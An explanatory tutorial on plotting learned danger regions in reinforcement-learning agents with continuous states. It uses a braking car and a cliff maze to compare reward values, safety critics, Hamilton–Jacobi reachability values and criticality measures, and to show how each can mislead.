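# Visualising learned danger regions in reinforcement learning agents with continuous states

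## What a heatmap of learned danger shows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Engineers set the rewards so that the behaviour they want produces a high total. For example, a driving agent might receive a small reward for each metre of progress and a large penalty for a crash. The state space is the set of all situations the agent can be in, and it is continuous when real numbers such as position and speed describe those situations.

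A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. We judge a policy by the sum of the rewards it earns, usually giving later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The state value V(s) is the expected total from state s onward under a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Both values depend on the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses V^π for the state value under a policy π and V* for the state value under the best possible policy.

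The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and a network trained to do this is called a critic. Q-learning, a standard method, moves the estimate Q(s,a) a little towards r + γ·max Q(s′,a′), where s′ is the state that followed and the maximum is over the actions available there. A crash lowers the estimate for the action that caused it. The estimates one step earlier also fall, but only once every action in the later state has a low estimate. A critic can therefore learn to give a low value to a state in which nothing bad has happened yet, and a heatmap of learned danger shows these low values.

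### From a network to a picture

A table can hold one value per state for a game with a few thousand positions. A continuous space has infinitely many states, so the critic is instead a network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that takes a distance and a speed and returns a value. The network accepts any distance and speed, but for combinations that never occurred in training, it extrapolates from training examples elsewhere in the state space.

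To draw a heatmap, one lays a grid over the state space, say 100 distances by 100 speeds, feeds each of the 10,000 pairs to the critic and colours each cell by the output. This does not require running the agent or a simulator. A critic for Q gives one number per action, and these must be reduced to one number per cell. One option is to take the largest, so that the colour shows the state's value if the agent takes its highest-rated action.

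Nakamura and Shibuya (2020), in *Topological Visualization Method for Understanding the Landscape of Value Functions*, consider this kind of plot the most powerful way to understand an agent's rules, provided the state space has no more than two dimensions. In their example, an agent learns to climb a virtual volcano and warm colours mark high value, so a designer can guess the agent's route by following the colours towards the warmer ones. Pictures of danger tend to use red for dangerous states instead, so it helps to check the legend first. They also warn that two cells side by side on the picture need not be one step apart for the agent, because there may be a wall between them.

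Some heatmaps average over visited states instead of querying a grid of states. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) maps a simulated navigation task this way. Each cell shows the mean learned value over the states that 100 runs visited there, and cells with fewer than 25 visits are grey. A grid of queries would have coloured those cells too, with hardly any evidence for the values shown.

### A car that has not crashed yet

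A braking car shows why a heatmap of learned danger is useful. Two numbers describe the car's state, its distance d to a wall and its speed v. The failure set consists of the states that are themselves failures, here contact with the wall. On a plot of speed against distance, this set is the line d = 0 along one edge, and finding it doesn't require a trained network.

Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most b metres per second each second. From speed v the car needs v/b seconds to stop, and its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², stopping takes 2 seconds and 10 metres. A car at that speed with less than 10 metres of road left cannot avoid failure, even though it has not hit anything yet. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the boundary is a curve, with values of 2.5 metres at 5 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s. The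 states with less road left than the stopping distance, together with the failure set, make up the danger region in its strict sense, the states from which failure is unavoidable. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) has a similar example with a car at 80 km/h, which cannot avoid failure at 1 metre from the curb but has plenty of options at 1 kilometre. With b = 5 m/s², the boundary for that speed is at about 49 metres.

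Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) draw this plot in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with b = 10 m/s², which halves the distances. Their simulated car moves in steps of 0.1 seconds and keeps its starting speed throughout each step. Under that rule, the car in the example above needs 10.5 metres to stop instead of 10. A small gap of this kind between a learned boundary and the formula is therefore expected, and is not caused by an error in the critic.

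How strongly the danger region stands out also depends on γ. Even at full braking, a car just inside the boundary hits the wall after almost 2 seconds, or about 20 steps. If a crash gives a reward of −1 and every other reward is 0, the value of that state is about −0.82 with γ = 0.99 and about −0.12 with γ = 0.9. The crash is unavoidable in both cases, but on a shared colour scale the state would look much safer with γ = 0.9.

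Papers in this field use inconsistent terms for dangerous states, which matters when comparing heatmaps. Thomas and colleagues call a state "irrecoverable" if failure can no longer be avoided, as when a car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the same word, while *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses "unviable". "Unsafe" is the most misleading term because its definition varies. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it covers only states in which the car has crashed, so a car on a slope too steep for its engine is safe but unviable. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026), it covers every state from which no policy can guarantee avoiding failure. The braking car at 9 metres and 10 m/s is safe by the first definition and unsafe by the second.

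On an icy road, the best possible driver might survive a given state nine times in ten. Failure from that state is not inevitable, but no policy can guarantee avoiding it. A danger region in a random environment therefore needs a stated probability, and a picture without one is hard to interpret.

### Danger for the best driver and danger for this one

The car and its brakes determine the 10-metre boundary, which assumes the best possible driver. An agent that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 20 metres to stop from the same speed, so it also crashes from the states between 10 and 20 metres. Its danger region is therefore larger than the unavoidable one. No agent's danger region can be smaller than the unavoidable one, because if a policy avoids failure from some state, failure from that state was avoidable.

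Yang and colleagues prove the matching result for safe regions, that the region where one policy stays safe always lies inside the largest safe region any policy could achieve. They also plot the policy's safe region during training. After 10 iterations it is small, and fast cars crash from positions where they still had room to brake. After 10,000 iterations it comes close to the largest possible region. The region provably only grows under their training method, so the steady expansion is partly due to that method and can't be counted on with every agent.

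A red cell can therefore mean either that a crash is unavoidable from that state or that this agent would crash where a better policy would not. To prevent an unavoidable crash, an engineer has to change the brakes or make the car slow down earlier, whereas a crash peculiar to the agent calls for more training. The critic's learning method determines which kind of danger it estimates. Q-learning, which uses a maximum over actions in its update, is meant to estimate the values of the best possible policy. Sarsa is a similar method, but it updates towards the action the agent actually takes next, so it is meant to estimate the values of the current policy, including any random exploratory moves. Near a hazard those moves can greatly reduce the agent's return, so the two methods can colour the same cell differently even when both have learned well.

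### A maze with cliffs

Unlike the braking car, which crashes because of its momentum, the agent in a second example has none. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) built a continuous cliff maze to see how a learned picture changes during training. The maze is a 10-by-10-unit square, and the state is the agent's coordinates. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves 0.5 units up, down, left or right at each step. Reaching the goal in the bottom right corner gives a reward of +10. Two cliffs in the middle leave a gap 0.3 units high between them. Entering a cliff gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, or run.

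Each step is longer than the gap is high, so inside the gap any move up or down lands on a cliff, and only moves left and right are safe. Every state outside the cliffs has at least one safe move, so under the best possible policy the danger region is only the cliffs. A plot of V* would show the gap as a good place to be, since an optimal agent walks straight through it. But an agent that picks among the four actions at random falls with probability one half on each step there, so its chance of surviving three such steps is one in eight.

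The maze thus shows that "danger" can mean either being in a bad state or being in a state where a wrong move is fatal. State value (V) measures how bad a state is. Identifying states where a wrong move is fatal requires criticality, which is how much the choice of action in a state changes the expected outcome, and a plot of V alone does not show it.

An agent may also visit very little of a continuous space. In the maze, if every episode starts at exactly the same corner and every step measures exactly 0.5, the agent can occupy only the points of a 21 by 21 lattice, 441 in all, including those in the cliffs. At most one row of that lattice runs through the gap. Almost all the cells in a 100 by 100 heatmap would then represent states the agent has never occupied.

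### The first value surfaces

Researchers drew such pictures long before deep reinforcement learning, as surfaces in perspective rather than coloured maps, and from early on the pictures partly recorded failures. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Boyan and Moore (1995) plotted true value functions for small continuous tasks next to learned ones, with value measured as cost, so lower is better. In their simplest task, the agent crosses a unit square to the far corner in steps of 0.05 that cost 0.5 each, and the true remaining cost is a tilted plane, 20 − 10x − 10y. They tried to learn it with a quadratic surface, which should have been easy because quadratics include every plane.

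The computation diverged. Early on, the correct intermediate values are flat across most of the square and bend down only near the goal. A quadratic cannot take that shape without also dipping at the corner opposite the goal. The next round of updates uses the dip as if it were correct, so nearby points appear to reach the goal more easily by stepping away from it, and the dip deepens with every round. The resulting policy was the reverse of the correct one.

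Boyan and Moore then added two oval puddles, with a penalty for stepping through them. Local weighted regression, which fits each neighbourhood of the space separately, could match the true surface almost perfectly, but it diverged when it learned the surface from its own earlier estimates. A neural network with 80 hidden units diverged on a third task, in which a car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another.

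Sutton (1996), in a reply also titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported good results on all of these tasks. He represented the space with several overlapping grids, so that an update in one place had little effect far away, and trained the agent on the states it visited during complete trials. His version of the puddle world gives a penalty of 1 for each step plus, inside a puddle, 400 times the distance to its nearest edge. The puddles have a radius of 0.1, so the largest extra penalty is about 40 per step. Entering a puddle does not end the trial, so an agent can cross one and still reach the goal, whereas it cannot cross a cliff.

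One of Sutton's plots is a reason to read these heatmaps cautiously. It shows the learned surface for the hill car before the car had reached the goal. The estimates had started at zero, and the only reward so far had been −1 per step. The agent had no experience of where the goal was, so any differences in height on that surface must come mostly from where the car had been driving.

The two papers also disagree about training. Boyan and Moore's remedy was to assign values using simulated runs to the goal, but Sutton found that learning from complete outcomes alone gave clearly worse performance. Someone reading a heatmap mainly needs to know that the same task can produce a correct or incorrect surface, depending on the kind of function and how it learns. Boyan and Moore could measure the error in their surfaces because they had computed the true values separately, using a grid of 100 by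 100 states for the simplest task.

### Questions to bring to the picture

A reader first needs to know what the heatmap plots. The colour may represent expected reward, the output of a safety critic (a network trained to predict failure separately from reward), or criticality. It may describe the best possible policy or the agent's own.

A heatmap of learned danger may also be wrong about the environment. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks for this in a simple simulated vehicle task by plotting the learned safe region at one fixed heading beside a reference boundary. The boundary comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a numerical method for finding the states from which a system can avoid failure. Few tasks are small enough for this method, but without some such comparison even a sharply defined danger region shows only what the network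 has learned.

Finally, a correct heatmap does not establish whether the agent uses the values displayed. In many systems, including that of Thomas and colleagues, one network picks the actions and a separate critic network shapes that policy during training. The policy can then run without the critic. Even an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q depends only on how the actions rank within a state. Adding 100 to every action value in one state would completely change the colour of that state's cell on a heatmap of V, but the agent would still choose the same action there.

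## Plotting values and safety critics

Any agent trained with a reward critic already has a state value, V(s), that can be plotted. On a danger heatmap of V, red means the agent can expect little reward from that state. Danger is one possible cause of a low value, and in many tasks it is not the main one.

### Reward value mixes danger with distance

In the cliff maze, suppose γ = 0.99 and every step earns 0 unless it reaches the goal or a cliff. An agent that walks to the goal in n steps receives the reward of 10 on its last step, so its starting state is worth 10·0.99ⁿ⁻¹. An open state near the start, 36 steps from the goal, is worth 10·0.99³⁵ = 7.03. The gap between the cliffs, 18 steps from the goal, is worth 8.43. A heatmap of V* would show a higher value for the gap than for the open state, although two of the four moves from the gap are fatal.

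A larger penalty for falling does not fix this. V* is the value of making the best move in every state, and the best move never lands on a cliff, so the penalty does not affect V*. *Assured RL* (2020) has a similar maze, with +10 at the goal, no reward for moving and walls that the agent must not touch. Because of discounting, the best route runs through a narrow corridor where many moves hit a wall. The paper's standard Q-learning agent gets a reward of −∞ for hitting a wall, but V* in the corridor is still a discounted 10.

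If the agent sometimes slips, danger does lower the value, but the rewards determine by how much. Suppose the next move in the gap is fatal with probability 0.15 and the agent otherwise reaches the goal as before. The gap is then worth 0.85·8.43 − 0.15 = 7.02, about the same as a safe state 36 steps from the goal. At the low end of the scale, an agent that circles forever in an open corner earns 0 and one about to fall earns −1, but their colours are hard to tell apart on a scale from −1 to 10.

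One remedy is to split the reward into components and plot only the penalties. For any single policy, the component values add up to the total value, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In the slipping example, the goal component is 7.17 and the cliff component is −0.15, while a perfectly safe state has a cliff component of 0. Plotting the cliff component on its own colour scale would make this difference visible.

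*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three simulated mazes to test agents that learn reward and punishment as separate value functions. It aims to improve navigation rather than visualisation, and it reports that the split improved early learning. It also identifies a weakness in learning the two functions independently and combining them only when the agent picks an action. This weakness affects heatmaps too, because if each component uses its own best action in its updates, the cliff component describes an agent that only avoids cliffs. To show the danger to the real agent, the penalty critic has to evaluate the policy that agent follows.

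### The probability of failure, with and without a discount

A safety critic goes further and learns from failures alone. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one on a signal c that is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Their critic estimates

Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q_risk(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the agent's policy picks there, and E stands for the average over what can happen next. The factor (1 − c) stops the sum at the first failure, so each run counts once at most. With γ = 1, the result is the probability that the agent ever fails. With a smaller γ, a failure n steps away counts only γⁿ.

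The values then run from 0 to 1 and can be mistaken for ordinary probabilities. At γ = 0.9, a state certain to fail in 10 steps has a value of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, about the same as a state with a 39% chance of failing on the next step and no risk afterwards. Treating only values above 0.3 as dangerous would miss every certain failure more than 11 steps away.

γ can be read as the chance that the run continues after each step. The discounted value is then the probability that failure comes before a random stop, which at γ = 0.9 comes after 10 steps on average. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reading for the opposite quantity, a discounted probability of arriving safely, which is also higher when the agent arrives sooner. It adds that, for a fixed policy, discounting never changes which states have a value above zero. By the same reasoning, a discounted failure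 probability of exactly 0 means that the agent never fails. But at γ = 0.9, a certain failure 50 steps away has a value of 0.005, which readers will not be able to distinguish from 0 on a heatmap.

The probability of failure within k steps avoids the problem. It is 1 in the failure set for every k. In any other state, it is 0 for k = 0, and for larger k it is the average, over possible next states, of the probability of failure within k − 1 steps. The state that fails in exactly 10 steps has probability 1 for k = 10 and 0 for k = 9. However, whoever makes the plot has to choose k, and a critic needs either a separate output for each k or the number of remaining steps as an extra input. Instead of using a critic, one can run the policy many times from each cell, or train a classifier on states labelled by whether a failure soon followed, as in the fear model.

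The discounted value is a weighted average of all the k-step probabilities, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ on each k. At γ = 0.9, the first three weights are 0.1 for k = 0, 0.09 for k = 1 and 0.081 for k = 2. A discounted heatmap therefore combines many k-step heatmaps and gives the most weight to short horizons.

A safety critic also gives one number per action, and the way of combining them changes the plot. Thananjeyan and colleagues illustrate theirs on a two-dimensional maze by averaging over 100 sampled actions in each cell. In the gap of the cliff maze, if the agent makes no mistakes after its next move, the average over the four moves would be γ/2, which is the risk of moving at random. The minimum would be 0, the risk of the safest move.

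In the training setup of Thananjeyan and colleagues, a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's value for the proposed action is too high, and the critic learns from runs that include these takeovers. A heatmap of the critic therefore shows the risk when the two policies work together. A state can look safe even if the ordinary policy would crash from there by itself, because the recovery policy usually prevents the crash.

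Some critics estimate an expected cost instead of a probability. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) describes a common version in which a state's cost is the amount by which it exceeds a safety limit, and the critic estimates the discounted sum of these costs. This total can exceed 1, and it combines how often violations occur with how serious they are. A value of 0.1 may mean a slight violation in every run or a serious one in a tenth of the runs. Li and colleagues also object to training with a limit on expected cost, because the average can stay within the limit while individual runs violate the safety requirement.

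### The Hamilton–Jacobi safety value

Instead of how likely failure is, one can ask how close to it the agent has to come. The answer is the safety value of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the method behind the reference boundary in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from a margin h(s), a number that is negative in the failure set and positive outside it, such as the distance to an obstacle. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, define the value as the smallest margin over the whole future run, under the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. It satisfies

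V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows action a. If V(s) is below zero, every policy ends in failure. If it is above zero, V(s) is the margin left at the worst moment of the best run. The formula adds nothing up, so the distance to a goal plays no part.

For the braking car, let h be the distance d to the wall, and let the simulated car continue past the wall so that d can become negative. The best policy is to brake fully, so the smallest margin is the distance left after stopping, V(d,v) = d − v²/(2b). At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², V is d − 10, which gives −1 metre for a car 9 metres from the wall and +2 metres for a car 12 metres away. The zero contour is exactly the stopping curve, and each colour shows the margin in metres.

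A solver can compute this on a grid by starting with V = h and applying the formula repeatedly. If the car is at 9 metres and 10 m/s, with half-second steps, full braking takes it to 4.625, 1.5, −0.375 and finally −1 metres. The value of its cell starts at 9 and goes through the same four numbers, one per sweep over the grid, so the cell still looks safe after two sweeps. Stopping the computation early therefore means looking only a few steps ahead.

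That short-sighted value can also be intentional. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, define a safety value for a limited time horizon and obtain the permanent value by letting the horizon grow. In a task without randomness, the limited-horizon value shows the states from which failure within that time is unavoidable. They also explain that a network is useful here because the computing resources a grid needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and in practice grid solvers have handled at most six.

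The choice of margin affects the picture. If the simulator stops at contact and records d = 0, no state ever gets a negative value and the danger region disappears. Recording −1 at contact restores the region, but then every state from which contact is unavoidable has the value −1, and the colour jumps at the boundary. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin with such a jump for a humanoid robot that has to avoid flying balls. In one of Tabbara and colleagues' tasks, a simulated humanoid puts an apple in a bowl, and the simulator records only whether the hand touched the bowl. They train a classifier to recognise contact and use its output as h, so the values on their map have no physical unit.

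The sign convention also differs between papers. Li et al. and Chen et al. use positive numbers for violations and swap the minimum and maximum, so their danger regions lie above zero. Ganai et al. set h to 0 in every state without a violation, so their safe region has a single colour and the plot doesn't show how close to the wall a car stops.

### Why learned safety values use a discount

The formula has wrong solutions as well as the right one. A grid solver can start from h, but a network starts from more or less arbitrary values and can get stuck on a wrong solution. Suppose h always lies between −20 and 20 and the network outputs −50 in every state. The formula then gives min{h(s), −50} = −50 everywhere, so training has nothing to correct and the whole map stays red. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing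 Reachable Sets* that any constant below the lowest possible margin satisfies the formula.

An update that is a contraction doesn't have this problem. Applied to any two estimates, it brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor, so every starting point leads to the same solution. Discounted reward updates are contractions, with γ as the factor. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount into the safety update in 2019 for this reason. With negative margins for failure, their version is

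V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)}.

The formula now always gives the current margin a little weight, even when the smallest margin is still to come. While the car brakes, its distance to the wall only shrinks, so the formula reduces to a weighted average of the distances along the way, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ on the distance after k steps. This average is larger than the smallest distance, so the car looks safer than it is.

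Discounting can move the zero contour substantially. For the car at 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the true boundary is at 10 metres. The discounted contour is at 9.9 metres for γ = 0.999, 9.3 metres for γ = 0.99 and 5.2 metres for γ = 0.9. A car at 8 metres will hit the wall whatever it does, but with γ = 0.9 its value is +2.8, so the heatmap wrongly marks it as safe. This is a false-safe state, and it occurs even if the network has learned the discounted formula perfectly.

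Discounting also makes the zero contour depend on the scale of h, whereas without a discount it depends only on the sign of h. For example, if every metre past the wall counted as ten in h, the discounted contour would move back towards 10 metres, even though the car is the same.

Akametalu and colleagues use a slightly different discounted value and find that no particular contour marks the danger region, but two contours bracket it. The zero contour encloses too little, and the contour at L(1 − e^(−λτ)) encloses at least the whole region. Here L is the largest margin on the map, λ is the discount rate and τ is an upper limit on the time until the worst moment. Their test system moves like the braking car but must stay between positions 0 and 4 and between speeds −3 and 3. With τ = 2, the outer contour lies at 0.18L for λ = 0.1 and at 0.33L for λ = 0.2, and the lower rate gave the tighter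 bracket. It would be sensible to draw both contours when plotting a discounted safety value, provided the bounds fit the formula in use.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, claim to keep the correct contour while still discounting. They multiply the margin at time t by e^(−λt) before taking the minimum. This factor is always positive, so it cannot make a safe margin unsafe or the reverse. They prove that the resulting update is a contraction and report close agreement with reference solutions.

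However, this approach makes the result harder to plot. Akametalu and colleagues had considered the same form in 2018 but rejected it because it also shrinks positive margins. With a discount rate of 0.1 per second, a car that stops with 5 metres to spare has a value of 1.84 over a 10-second horizon and 0.01 over a one-minute horizon. With an unlimited horizon, every safe state has a value of exactly 0, so the safe region is flat and lies at the contour level. Small errors in the network could then make patches of that region look dangerous.

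A more common approach is to raise γ towards 1 during training. Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.9 to 0.99 for a comparison critic. In simulation, that critic still marked about half or more of the doomed states as safe, though they attribute this mainly to its one-step updates. Each update passes information about a fall back by only one step, so states long before the fall take many updates to reflect it. Their own method looks ahead a random number of steps and takes the worst margin over those steps. It includes the critic's estimate for the last state only some of the time, and less often after a long look ahead. This makes the update a contraction without mixing in the current margin.

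### Critics with only two values

A plotter who needs only the boundary can do without margins. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, use a signal i(s) that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and train a critic to satisfy

b(s,a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s))·min b(s′,a′),

where the minimum is over the next action a′. The correct solution is 1 if failure is unavoidable after action a and 0 if it is avoidable. A state belongs to the danger region if all its actions have the value 1. There is no discount, so a crash in 200 steps counts as much as a crash in two.

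Without a discount, there is again more than one solution. One is 1 everywhere, which gives a completely red map. Castellano and colleagues prove that in every other solution, the agent can avoid failure forever from any state marked safe, and that it cannot enter such a safe region from outside. An exact solution can therefore be too cautious, but it never marks an unsafe state as safe.

The braking car shows how overcautious a critic can be. If the car cannot reverse, a critic that places the wall 50 metres too close would draw the stopping curve in the wrong place but still satisfy the equation everywhere. This is because full braking keeps a car on the safe side of the shifted curve, and no car on the other side can get back across. To exclude such solutions, Castellano and colleagues give the network some states and actions that they already know to be safe. A single example of a car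 standing still 10 centimetres from the wall would rule out the 50-metre error.

The test case is a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The plots use angle and angular velocity as axes, with a separate panel for each of three actions (full torque in either direction, and none), so the actions don't have to be combined into one number. The panels appear next to a numerically computed safe region. The plots are still necessary because the proof covers only exact solutions, and a network can be checked against the equation only at the transitions in its data.

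Binary values are less useful for an agent that acts partly at random. Castellano and colleagues also define a binary value for a given policy, which is 1 if failure has any positive probability under that policy. An agent that sometimes moves at random in the cliff maze could eventually reach a cliff from any open state. Its binary map would be red everywhere, while the map for the safest policy would be red only on the cliffs.

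### The current policy or the safest one

Every type of safety critic has one version for the agent's current policy and another for the safest possible policy. A car at 15 metres and 10 m/s has a Hamilton–Jacobi value of −5 metres for the driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² and +5 metres for the safest policy, so the same cell would have opposite colours on the two heatmaps.

A safety critic's training target determines whether it estimates danger under the current policy or under the safest one, much as the target distinguishes Sarsa from Q-learning. The critic in *Recovery RL* learns from the action the policy picks next, whereas Tabbara and colleagues use the safest next action. The safest policy need not resemble the one that earns the most reward, because it gives up any amount of progress for a little more safety.

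Plotting can blur the distinction again if each cell shows the value of the safest action according to a critic for the current policy. That value is the outcome of one ideal action followed by the agent's usual behaviour. At 15 metres, the cautious braker would brake fully for a tenth of a second and then return to 2.5 m/s², which gives a value of about −4 metres. The caption should state that this is neither the danger under the braker's own policy nor the unavoidable danger.

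A plot can show the agent's own runs on top of a map for the safest policy. Li and colleagues do this for a simulated quadrotor, marking the zero contour with a dashed line and collisions with red crosses. If a run passes through the area mapped as safe and then ends in a collision, either the critic was wrong or the agent failed to avoid a collision that it could have avoided.

The table shows which question each quantity can be used to answer. None of these quantities measures criticality, which requires comparing the actions in a state.

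| Question | Quantity to plot | Danger appears as | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much reward can the agent expect? | Reward value V(s) | Low values | A safe state far from the goal can look worse than a risky one near it |
| How much reward does the agent lose to failures? | Penalty component of V(s) | Strongly negative values | Late penalties shrink with the discount |
| How likely is this agent to fail, if early failures count more? | Discounted failure probability | Values near 1 | A certain but distant failure looks like a small risk |
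| How likely is this agent to fail within k steps? | k-step failure probability | Values near 1 | A failure at step k + 1 is invisible |
| How much violation can this agent expect? | Discounted expected cost | High values | Frequent slight violations look like rare serious ones |
| How close will this agent come to failure? | Hamilton–Jacobi value for the current policy | Values below 0 | A better policy might survive in the red area |
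| Can any policy avoid failure, and by what margin? | Hamilton–Jacobi value for the safest policy | Values below 0 | The agent may crash from a safe cell, and discounting can shrink the danger region |
| Can any policy avoid failure at all? | Binary critic for the safest policy | The value 1 for every action | It shows no margin, and overcautious maps also satisfy the equation |

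## Plotting how much the choice of action matters

A car travelling at 10 m/s, 5 metres from a wall, will crash whatever the driver does if it needs 10 metres to stop. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it hits the wall on the sixth step whether the driver brakes fully from the start or coasts for one step first. If a crash gives −1 and γ = 0.99, both actions are worth about −0.95. The state has a very low value but no criticality, because the next action does not change the return. By contrast, the gap in the cliff maze has a high value under the best policy and high criticality, because two of the four possible moves are fatal.

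On a plot of speed against distance, criticality therefore colours only a thin strip just outside the stopping curve, whereas a safety value colours the whole region behind the curve, where a crash is unavoidable. At 10 m/s, a car with between 10 and 11 metres left can stop if it brakes now, but one step of coasting uses up a metre and leaves it too late to stop. With more than 11 metres left, it can coast for one step and still stop.

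### Four ways to compare the actions

Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, describe criticality as proportional to the variance of the optimal Q across the available actions:

Var(s) = (1/|A|) · Σₐ (Q(s,a) − Q̄(s))²,

where |A| is the number of actions and Q̄(s) is their average Q. They wanted to speed up learning and expected a human trainer to supply the numbers, but a trained critic can supply them too.

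Suppose that in the gap Q(right) is 8.43, Q(left) is 8.26 because the agent has to come back, and Q(up) and Q(down) are −1. The average is 3.67, the deviations from it are 4.76, 4.59, −4.67 and −4.67, and the variance, which is the mean of their squares, is 21.8. On the open floor 36 steps from the goal, the two moves towards the goal have Q = 7.03 and the two moves away from it have Q = 6.89, so the variance is about 0.005.

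In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) derive the same quantity from the variance of the return. The return from a state varies partly because of the action and partly because of chance afterwards. They subtract the average variance that remains once the action is fixed from the total variance, which leaves the variance of Q across actions. If a car on an icy bend skids off half the time whatever the driver does, the return varies a lot but the criticality is 0.

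Karino and colleagues tested the measure on a maze of 121 cells with a column of cliffs and one opening, and the variance was highest in the opening. In the video game Breakout, the measure picked out frames in which the paddle had to move towards the ball, but not a later frame in which the paddle was already certain to hit it. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues used the variance in their continuous version of the maze to show that an agent can lose criticality during training.

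Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average from the best:

maxₐ Q(s,a) − Q̄(s).

This is the expected loss from one random action if the agent otherwise takes its highest-rated action. It is 4.76 in the gap and 0.07 on the open floor. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), a method for choosing clips that summarise an agent's behaviour, uses the highest action value minus the lowest, maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a), which is 9.43 in the gap and 0.14 on the open floor. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents using a later variant, the highest value minus the second highest.

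The table adds two imaginary states to the maze: a passage where only moving right is safe, and a pocket with cliffs on all four sides.

| State | V* | Variance | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 7.03 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Gap, two safe moves | 8.43 | 21.8 | 4.76 | 9.43 | 0.17 |
| Passage, one safe move | 8.43 | 16.7 | 7.07 | 9.43 | 9.43 |
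| Pocket, no safe move | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four measures give 0 for the pocket, so a criticality map alone cannot identify a doomed state. The measures differ on the two passages. An agent moving at random is more likely to fall from the passage with one safe move than from the gap, but that passage has the lower variance. Variance is highest when half the actions are good and half are bad, and it decreases as the share of bad actions rises above half.

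Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection using an example with 21 actions. If the agent's chosen action earns 100 and the other 20 earn −100, choosing any other action lowers the reward by 200, and the variance is about 1,814. If the rewards instead run from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, a random action lowers the reward by only 100 on average, but the variance is about 3,667. Subtracting the average reward from the best gives about 190 and 100, which ranks the two cases correctly.

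Best minus worst doesn't distinguish between one fatal action and three. It also depends heavily on the critic's rating of a single action. Grushin and colleagues warn that the action an agent rates worst may not be a bad one, in which case the measure understates how much is at stake. Best minus second best is the least suitable measure for showing danger. The gap scores only 0.17 because it has two safe moves. A harmless patch of open floor 20 steps from the goal and directly in line with the gap gets the same score, because every move except right wastes two steps there.

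For a danger heatmap, best minus average is usually the easiest of the four measures to interpret, because it is in units of reward and rises as more actions become fatal.

### Entropy of the policy

Some agents have no Q-values to plot, only a policy that gives each action a probability π(a|s). The entropy of these probabilities, H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s)·log π(a|s), is high when the agent chooses almost evenly among actions and 0 when it always takes the same one. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if its entropy is below a threshold. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses entropy because its method produces no Q-values. It calls its measure negative entropy but gives the formula for entropy, so a map that uses this formula and colours high values as critical will be inverted.

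Suppose the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q. On the open floor, it chooses almost evenly among four moves, so the entropy of its choice is close to 2 bits. In the gap, it chooses almost evenly between left and right, so the entropy is about 1 bit. In the passage with one safe move, the entropy is almost 0.

However, these numbers depend on how random the policy is. If the probabilities were proportional to e^(100·Q), the agent would go right nearly every time both in the gap and on the open floor in line with it. The entropy would be almost 0 in both places, although a wrong move on the open floor reduces the expected return by only 0.17. Huang and colleagues point out that ordinary training can produce nearly deterministic policies, for which every state counts as critical. They therefore used soft actor-critic, a method that rewards the policy for acting randomly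 wherever this barely reduces its return.

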